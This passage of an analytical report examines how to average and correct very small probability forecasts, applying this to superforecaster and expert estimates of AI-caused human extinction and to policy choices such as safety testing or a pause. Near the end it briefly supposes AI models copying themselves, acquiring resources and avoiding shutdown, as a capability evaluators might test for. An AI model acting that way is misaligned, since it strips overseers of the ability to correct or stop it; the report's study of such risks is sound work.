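The mean of the four forecasts is almost nine times their geometric mean. Ninety percent of the mean comes from the person who said 10%, and the person who said 0.01% could change her forecast a hundredfold with little effect on the mean. The geometric mean gives equal weight to equal ratios, so a single forecaster can pull it down by giving an extremely small number, or reduce it to zero by rounding a forecast to zero. The median ignores both extremes, but with an even number of forecasts it depends on the scale used, because the point halfway between 0.1% and 1% is 0.55% on a percentage scale and 0.32% on a log-odds scale.

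The best average depends on why the forecasters disagree. If each has a different theory and exactly one theory is right, with all four equally likely, the overall probability is the arithmetic mean, 2.8%. If they have the same information and differ only because of random errors in log-odds, the errors tend to cancel in the geometric mean. An organiser who doesn't know why they disagree should probably report all four forecasts along with any average.

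The Good Judgment Project made its average forecasts more accurate by moving them closer to 0% or 100%, partly because an average is too cautious when forecasters know different things. In 2014 Jonathan Baron and others from the project added that random errors also pull an average of percentages toward 50%, because a forecast near 0% or 100% can err further toward the middle than toward the end of the scale.

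Satopää and colleagues included the forecasters' caution in a statistical model. They treated each forecaster's log-odds as the log-odds that all the available information would support, multiplied by a constant, plus random error. A constant below 1 means forecasters are too cautious, and dividing their log-odds by it corrects for this. The constant could differ between five levels of self-rated expertise, but they assumed it was the same for all 166 questions within each level.

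That assumption is risky for rare events, because multiplying log-odds moves every forecast away from 50%, whatever the base rate. Suppose an event has a base rate of 0.1%, and two forecasters each have separate evidence that triples the odds, so each forecasts 0.3%. Together their evidence multiplies the odds by nine, so the right combined forecast is about 0.9%. Multiplying the log-odds of 0.3% by 1.5 gives 0.017%, which is over fifty times too low and well below the base rate, even though both forecasters had evidence that the event was more likely than that.

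A better correction would move the average away from the base rate, but that requires knowing the base rate. The tournament evidence doesn't establish how well either correction works for probabilities below 1%, because the question writers mostly looked for events with chances between 10% and 90%.

### Proposals for existential risk

Karger and colleagues proposed that tournaments about threats to humanity combine their conditional trees with the log score and with questions that fix the probability and ask for the outcome. For example, a forecaster would say what death toll a pandemic has a 1% chance of exceeding, and what toll it has a 0.1% chance of exceeding, instead of estimating the chance that it kills more than a million people.

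These answers also describe the tail that Taleb complains yes-or-no forecasts leave out. If the forecaster's 1% and 0.1% figures are 1 million and 10 million, they imply a Pareto tail index of 1, and a larger ratio between them implies a fatter tail. But she still has to tell 1% from 0.1% for her answers to mean anything, and the method can't help with an event that either happens or doesn't.

Karger and colleagues also want forecasters to practise on probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds. Simulations avoid the need for thousands of real forecasts, because the organiser sets the true chance and can immediately compare it with the forecaster's answer. The skill may not carry over to real wars and pandemics, and they acknowledge that a century of research has shown how hard it is to transfer training even between tasks that differ only superficially.

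For questions that nobody can score for decades, Karger and colleagues suggest having two teams of good forecasters predict each other's median forecast. The teams learn within days how accurate they were, and large misses would show that the forecasts are unstable. But Karger and colleagues acknowledge that agreement may reflect a shared misconception. For example, if both teams overestimate a 0.1% probability as 2%, they can still predict each other perfectly.

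They would also check forecasts for contradictions, such as a lower probability for war anywhere than for war in one region. Pinsent suggests showing forecasters what their answers imply. A forecaster who puts existential risk at 1% from all biological causes and 0.8% from natural pandemics would see that she attributes 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics, and might change one of the numbers.

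In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute and Morris announced plans to test several of these ideas. The institute planned to test whether top forecasters, given good incentives, could judge very small probabilities without contradicting themselves and could estimate known chances in simulated worlds. It was already testing new ways of asking, and gave comparison with reference risks as one it might try. As of October 2026, it does not appear to have published results from this work.

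The institute's post cites an argument that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat a catastrophe forecast at 0.000001% as if its chance were 0.001%. Pinsent replied that people are much more likely to write 0.001% when they should write 0.000001% than the reverse, because they so rarely think about chances that small. Compression would produce errors in that direction, and taking the median would protect a group's forecast from a few members whose estimates were far too low. But people who have never seen a rare event may also underestimate its chance, and if most of a group does, the median will be too low.

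## What this means for low estimates of AI catastrophe

Estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity are often small probabilities that nobody can check. In the XPT's final forecasts, from October 2022, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. They also forecast earlier dates:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
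|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, Karger gives the initial medians for 2100 as 0.5% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. Four months of argument more than halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

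Individual estimates varied widely around these medians. Among superforecasters and experts who gave an answer above zero, the fifth percentile was about one in a million and the ninety-fifth was 37%. Another seven people answered exactly zero, and according to *Variation in the extinction risk predictions*, six of them were superforecasters.

### Estimates from 2026

The newer estimates differ from the XPT's in the question asked, the kinds of people asked, or both. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Disempowerment is a broader outcome than extinction, and people who think the risk is tiny rarely choose to work on it. In September, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes extinction within the next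 decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In May and June 2026, the panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. An event that kills 50 people is very far from extinction, but the answers suggest that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction don't come from a belief that AI will be harmless.

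### 5% or 1 in 15 million

The institute also asked 912 college graduates the XPT's questions about extinction. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% for extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both estimates fall between the superforecasters' and the experts'.

The institute then asked the same group again, this time giving them ten examples of known probabilities. These included a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn will become president of the United States. People answered by filling in X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The first answer is 750,000 times lower than 5%, and the second is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

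The format and the examples changed together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* proposed testing them separately. One group would see the rare examples as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another would use "1 in X" with common examples, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

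Either change could plausibly lower the answers. In the medical experiments, "1 in X" made a risk feel larger, so a person who wants to convey "very unlikely" may need a bigger X. Examples also show people how small a probability can be. Karger reports that when the institute removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest remaining number. They may have been badly calibrated, or they may have used the number just to mean "very low".

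The lower answers aren't obviously better. If humanity had a steady 1 in 15 million chance of dying out every 78 years, it would last over a billion years on average. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which implies a chance of roughly 1 in 13,000 every 78 years. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, but that probably doesn't justify a chance more than a thousand times lower, especially since humans also face nuclear weapons and engineered diseases.

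So most of these people probably believed that extinction was very unlikely and had no particular number in mind. This is the report's best evidence that small judged probabilities carry little information, at least when the public judges an event that has never happened.

### Whether experts would change their answers too

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, argued that the effect was probably weaker among the XPT's participants because most of the experts already had considered views on these risks and superforecasters are used to converting between odds and percentages. A critic agreed but pointed out that even a much weaker effect would matter. If new wording lowered the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of a thousand, 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000.

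There is some reason to think that the way a question is presented affects experts' estimates. The forensic clinicians in the study by Slovic and colleagues gave lower estimates when their answer scale had finer divisions among the small probabilities. The XPT gave its participants a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. Karger mentions an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at perhaps 15%, which can seem small on a scale from 0% to 100%.

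However, the superforecasters' median answer for 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, so at least half of them were willing to write very small percentages. They had already considered much lower numbers when they gave 0.38% for 2100. This makes it unlikely that their 2100 estimate would drop by a factor of several hundred thousand, though a tenfold drop would not be surprising.

Nobody seems to have run the test. Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the examples on superforecasters or experts. He also described an early experiment with a few hundred people in which some ways of asking about low probabilities produced more accurate forecasts than others, but he wasn't sure the result would hold up.

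### Why 0.38% might be too high

The general reason to lower the estimate is that people overstate small probabilities, and are more likely to do so when they answer in percentages or are asked yes-or-no questions. The XPT provides two reasons that are more specific.

The tournament counted a catastrophe as extinction only if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive, which would be hard to bring about. Participants pointed out that tribes without contact with the outside world may have about 10,000 members in total. The superforecasters' median forecasts were a 2.13% chance that AI would kill at least 10% of humanity by 2100 and a 0.38% chance that it would cause extinction. Together, these imply that about one in six such catastrophes would end in extinction. For nuclear war, their medians of 4% and 0.074% imply about one in 54. These ratios are rough, because medians for different questions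 may come from different people. But it is easier to judge whether one in six AI catastrophes would end in extinction than whether 0.38% is the right probability. A reader who finds one in six too high, perhaps because an AI would have no reason to hunt down remote tribes, has a reason to lower the 0.38% estimate.

The other reason is that people who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates. Among the best fifth of superforecasters by this measure, the median estimate for human extinction caused by AI was 0.088%. Karger and colleagues also found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. This is weak evidence about the true risk, because superforecasters did better than experts on this measure mainly by being better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known and debated with for years. The two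 groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts.

### Why it might be too low

A wrong argument may convince a forecaster that AI can't kill everyone. The probability of that mistake can by itself exceed 0.38%.

The forecasts are also old. Participants last updated them a month before ChatGPT was released, and the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that both groups underestimated progress on three AI tests. Faster progress matters because the superforecasters' estimate depended heavily on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who replied gave a median of 1% for extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. Their median without that condition was 0.225%.

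If all of the risk came from AGI that arrived by 2070, those two figures would imply a 22.5% chance that AGI arrives by then. Raising that chance to 75% while keeping the 1% would give a risk of 0.75%, more than three times the original figure. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert on the LEAP panel now expects AGI by 2050, although the panel defines AGI differently from the XPT. This calculation assumes that faster progress doesn't change how dangerous AGI would be, and the tests that the forecasters misjudged measured only what AI can do, not how dangerous it is.

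Rounding to zero is a weaker reason. The seven people who answered 0% presumably didn't all think extinction was impossible, but changing their answers to 0.01% would barely change the median. Their zeros would affect a geometric mean much more.

### Two corrections to the same number

Correcting for compression with the log-odds model lowers the 0.38% estimate, while the formula for unsound arguments raises it. The compression correction here uses the slope of 0.5 and anchor of 30% from the earlier example. The log-odds of 0.38% are −5.57. Subtracting half the anchor's log-odds (−0.42) leaves −5.15, and dividing by the slope gives −10.29, a probability of about 0.003%, or 1 in 30,000.

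For the other correction, suppose that the forecaster's reasoning has a 5% chance of being unsound and that the risk is 10% if it is. The total is 0.38% × 95% + 10% × 5%, or about 0.9%. Other assumptions give other answers:

| Correction to 0.38% | Result |
|---|---|
| Compression, slope 0.5, anchor 30% | 0.003% |
| Compression, slope 0.5, anchor 10% | 0.013% |
| Compression, slope 0.8, anchor 30% | 0.12% |
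| 5% chance of unsound reasoning, 1% risk if unsound | 0.41% |
| 5% chance of unsound reasoning, 10% risk if unsound | 0.86% |
| 10% chance of unsound reasoning, 25% risk if unsound | 2.8% |

These parameters are all illustrative, since nobody has measured the compression in superforecasters' estimates of extinction or the chance that their reasoning is unsound. The spread in the results matters most. The two main examples, 0.003% and 0.9%, differ by a factor of about 250, whereas the superforecasters' and experts' estimates differed by a factor of eight.

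There are reasons to doubt both corrections. The compression formula would turn the superforecasters' estimate of 1 in a million for 2030 into about 1 in 430 billion. No one has grounds for that much confidence, so either their answers were less compressed than the example assumes or the compression doesn't follow this formula at such low probabilities. The formula for unsound arguments can count the same doubt twice. A superforecaster who thinks her arguments point to 0.01% may have written 0.38% because she had already allowed for those arguments being wrong.

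The two corrections don't cancel out. If the analyst first reverses the compression, then allows for a 5% chance that the reasoning is unsound and a 10% risk of catastrophe if it is, she gets 0.5%. Almost all of that comes from her own two guesses, so she would have got nearly the same answer if the superforecasters had said one in a million.

### Whether to ignore the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that estimates like these are too unreliable to guide policy. For very small probabilities, the evidence largely supports their premise that the estimates are unreliable. A forecaster's record can't show whether she is right about a 0.38% chance of extinction, and plausible corrections change the figure by a factor of hundreds. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* reaches a similar view after finding no combined forecast of existential risk that looked reliable,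 though its writer normally believes whatever forecasting sites say. Even Karger and colleagues warned shortly before the XPT that tournaments suit the subject badly, because feedback is slow and short-term proxies for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a stronger objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She argues that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and compares predictions of doom to religious arguments. Hubinger's forecast comes close to being untestable. If everyone is alive in ten years, that will barely favor a forecast of 0.1% over one of 10%, because survival is only 1.11 times as likely under the lower forecast. If everyone is dead, nobody will be left to check the forecast. But a forecast of negligible risk is just as hard to test, so the objection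 gives no reason to prefer the lower number.

A government that ignores the estimates still has to judge the risk, as Tetlock and colleagues argued against Taleb. Karger points out that debates about AI policy already rest on an unstated assumption that the danger is big enough to matter. An official who rejects every estimate and does nothing is assuming that the danger is too small to matter. She may be right, but others will find it harder to spot a mistake in an estimate she hasn't written down.

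The argument about track records also applies mainly to rare, extreme events. It gives much less reason to ignore forecasts of AI test scores, spending or minor accidents, because there are enough outcomes to show who forecasts them well. Narayanan and Kapoor can sensibly be read as arguing that nobody should put an estimate of 0.38%, 3% or 25% into a cost-benefit calculation as though it were a measurement.

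### Near-certainty that AI is safe

In *On Overconfidence*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that people dismiss the danger from AI with far more confidence than is justified. Someone who gives an event a one in a million chance is claiming that they could make a million equally difficult judgments of that kind and be wrong about once. Hardly anyone is that reliable on questions about future technology.

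The formula for unsound arguments shows how much someone would have to know to defend a total risk of AI catastrophe of one in a million. If the risk is 10% when her reasoning is unsound, the chance that it is unsound has to be below 1 in 100,000. If that chance is 5%, the risk when her reasoning is unsound has to be below 1 in 50,000.

Some tiny probabilities are easy to justify. A ticket has a 1 in 14 million chance of winning the British lottery because every combination is equally likely, and a random baby is unlikely to become president for a similar reason. Extinction from AI isn't one of millions of interchangeable outcomes, so a forecaster needs another reason to give such a low probability. A short time horizon may be one. Someone who was sure in 2022 that no AI could threaten humanity before 2030 had a better case for a very small probability than someone who was sure of the same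 thing about 2100. But an estimate of one in a million still left almost no room for error about the pace of progress.

Alexander's argument is much weaker against an estimate of 0.1%. If there is a 5% chance that the reasoning behind the estimate is unsound, the total can still be 0.1% as long as the risk in that case is below 2%. Someone who starts out thinking that new technologies very rarely threaten everyone can reasonably believe that. The argument therefore counts against the public's 1 in 30 million and the superforecasters' 1 in a million for 2030, but not clearly against the superforecasters' 0.38% for 2100.

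A low estimate for this century may also be weak evidence that AI is safe in the long run. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Karger says the sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, while the concerned group put it at 25%. But when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including the death of half of humanity, the sceptics said 30% and the concerned group said 40%. Much of their disagreement was about when AI would become dangerous.

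### Orders of magnitude and rankings

The evidence is poor that even the order of magnitude of these estimates is usable, let alone the exact figure. Individual forecasts in the XPT ranged from under one in a million to over one in three. The 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median estimate of total extinction risk was much narrower, with an upper end only about twice its lower end. But that interval shows how much the median might change with a different sample of superforecasters, not how far superforecasters as a group might be from the truth. The public's median moved by more than five orders of magnitude when the question was asked differently. A more modest suggestion is that the ranking of different risks is still usable.

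Forecasters' rankings of risks should be more reliable than their numerical estimates. The institute reports that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Some of them may think the world is fragile, and others may just use bigger numbers. If a forecaster's estimates are all ten times too high, comparing them with one another removes the error.

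The superforecasters' median estimates of the probability of human extinction by 2100 were 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war, 0.01% from engineered pathogens and 0.0043% from natural causes. Experts also rated extinction by 2100 as more likely from AI than from nuclear war. But superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause extinction by 2030, and more likely to kill 10% of humanity by 2100.

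People who have studied the risks also disagree about how to rank them. In his book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from engineered pandemics over the next century at about thirty times the risk from nuclear war. The superforecasters put extinction from nuclear war at about seven times the risk from engineered pathogens. These ratios differ by a factor of more than two hundred. Ord included disasters that permanently ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it. These forecasts fairly broadly support the claim that AI is among the largest extinction risks this century, but they differ on the order of the risks below it.

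### Decisions that depend on 0.1% or 1%

Some decisions should be the same whether the chance of extinction from AI is 0.1% or 1%. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 0.1% chance means 8.3 million expected deaths, and a 1% chance means 83 million. Suppose that independent safety tests of advanced AI would cost $10 billion and remove a hundredth of the risk. They would cost about $120,000 per expected life saved at 0.1% and $12,000 at 1%. Rich countries routinely spend more than either amount to prevent a death on the roads, so the tests would be worth funding in both cases. The case for funding them is even stronger if we count the future generations who would never be born.

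People who disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe may still agree on where to spend the next dollar for reducing existential risk. When the XPT's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share, even though their estimates of the danger from AI differed eightfold. They may have thought that other risks already received more money. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk when dividing $50 billion in a world with no existing spending.

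The exact probability matters more for measures with large downsides. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Suppose a pause would remove a tenth of the extinction risk but delay new medicines, causing three million deaths. If the extinction risk is 1%, the pause saves an expected 8.3 million lives and is clearly worth it. At 0.1% it saves 830,000, fewer than the delay kills. At the superforecasters' 0.38% it saves about 3.2 million, which is so close to three million that a small correction in either direction would settle the decision.

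A government that can't tell whether the risk of AI catastrophe is 0.1% or 1% could wait for evidence that distinguishes them. Karger asked the sceptics in the 2023 project what would change their minds by 2030. One answer was a finding by independent evaluators that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this only about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. A government could therefore pay for tests of these abilities now and agree in advance to take costlier measures if the evaluators find them. But by the sceptics' own estimates, this warning would come by 2030 in only about a tenth of the cases that end in catastrophe, since a 1% chance of the finding multiplied by a 1% risk after it is 0.01%, out of a total risk of 0.1%.
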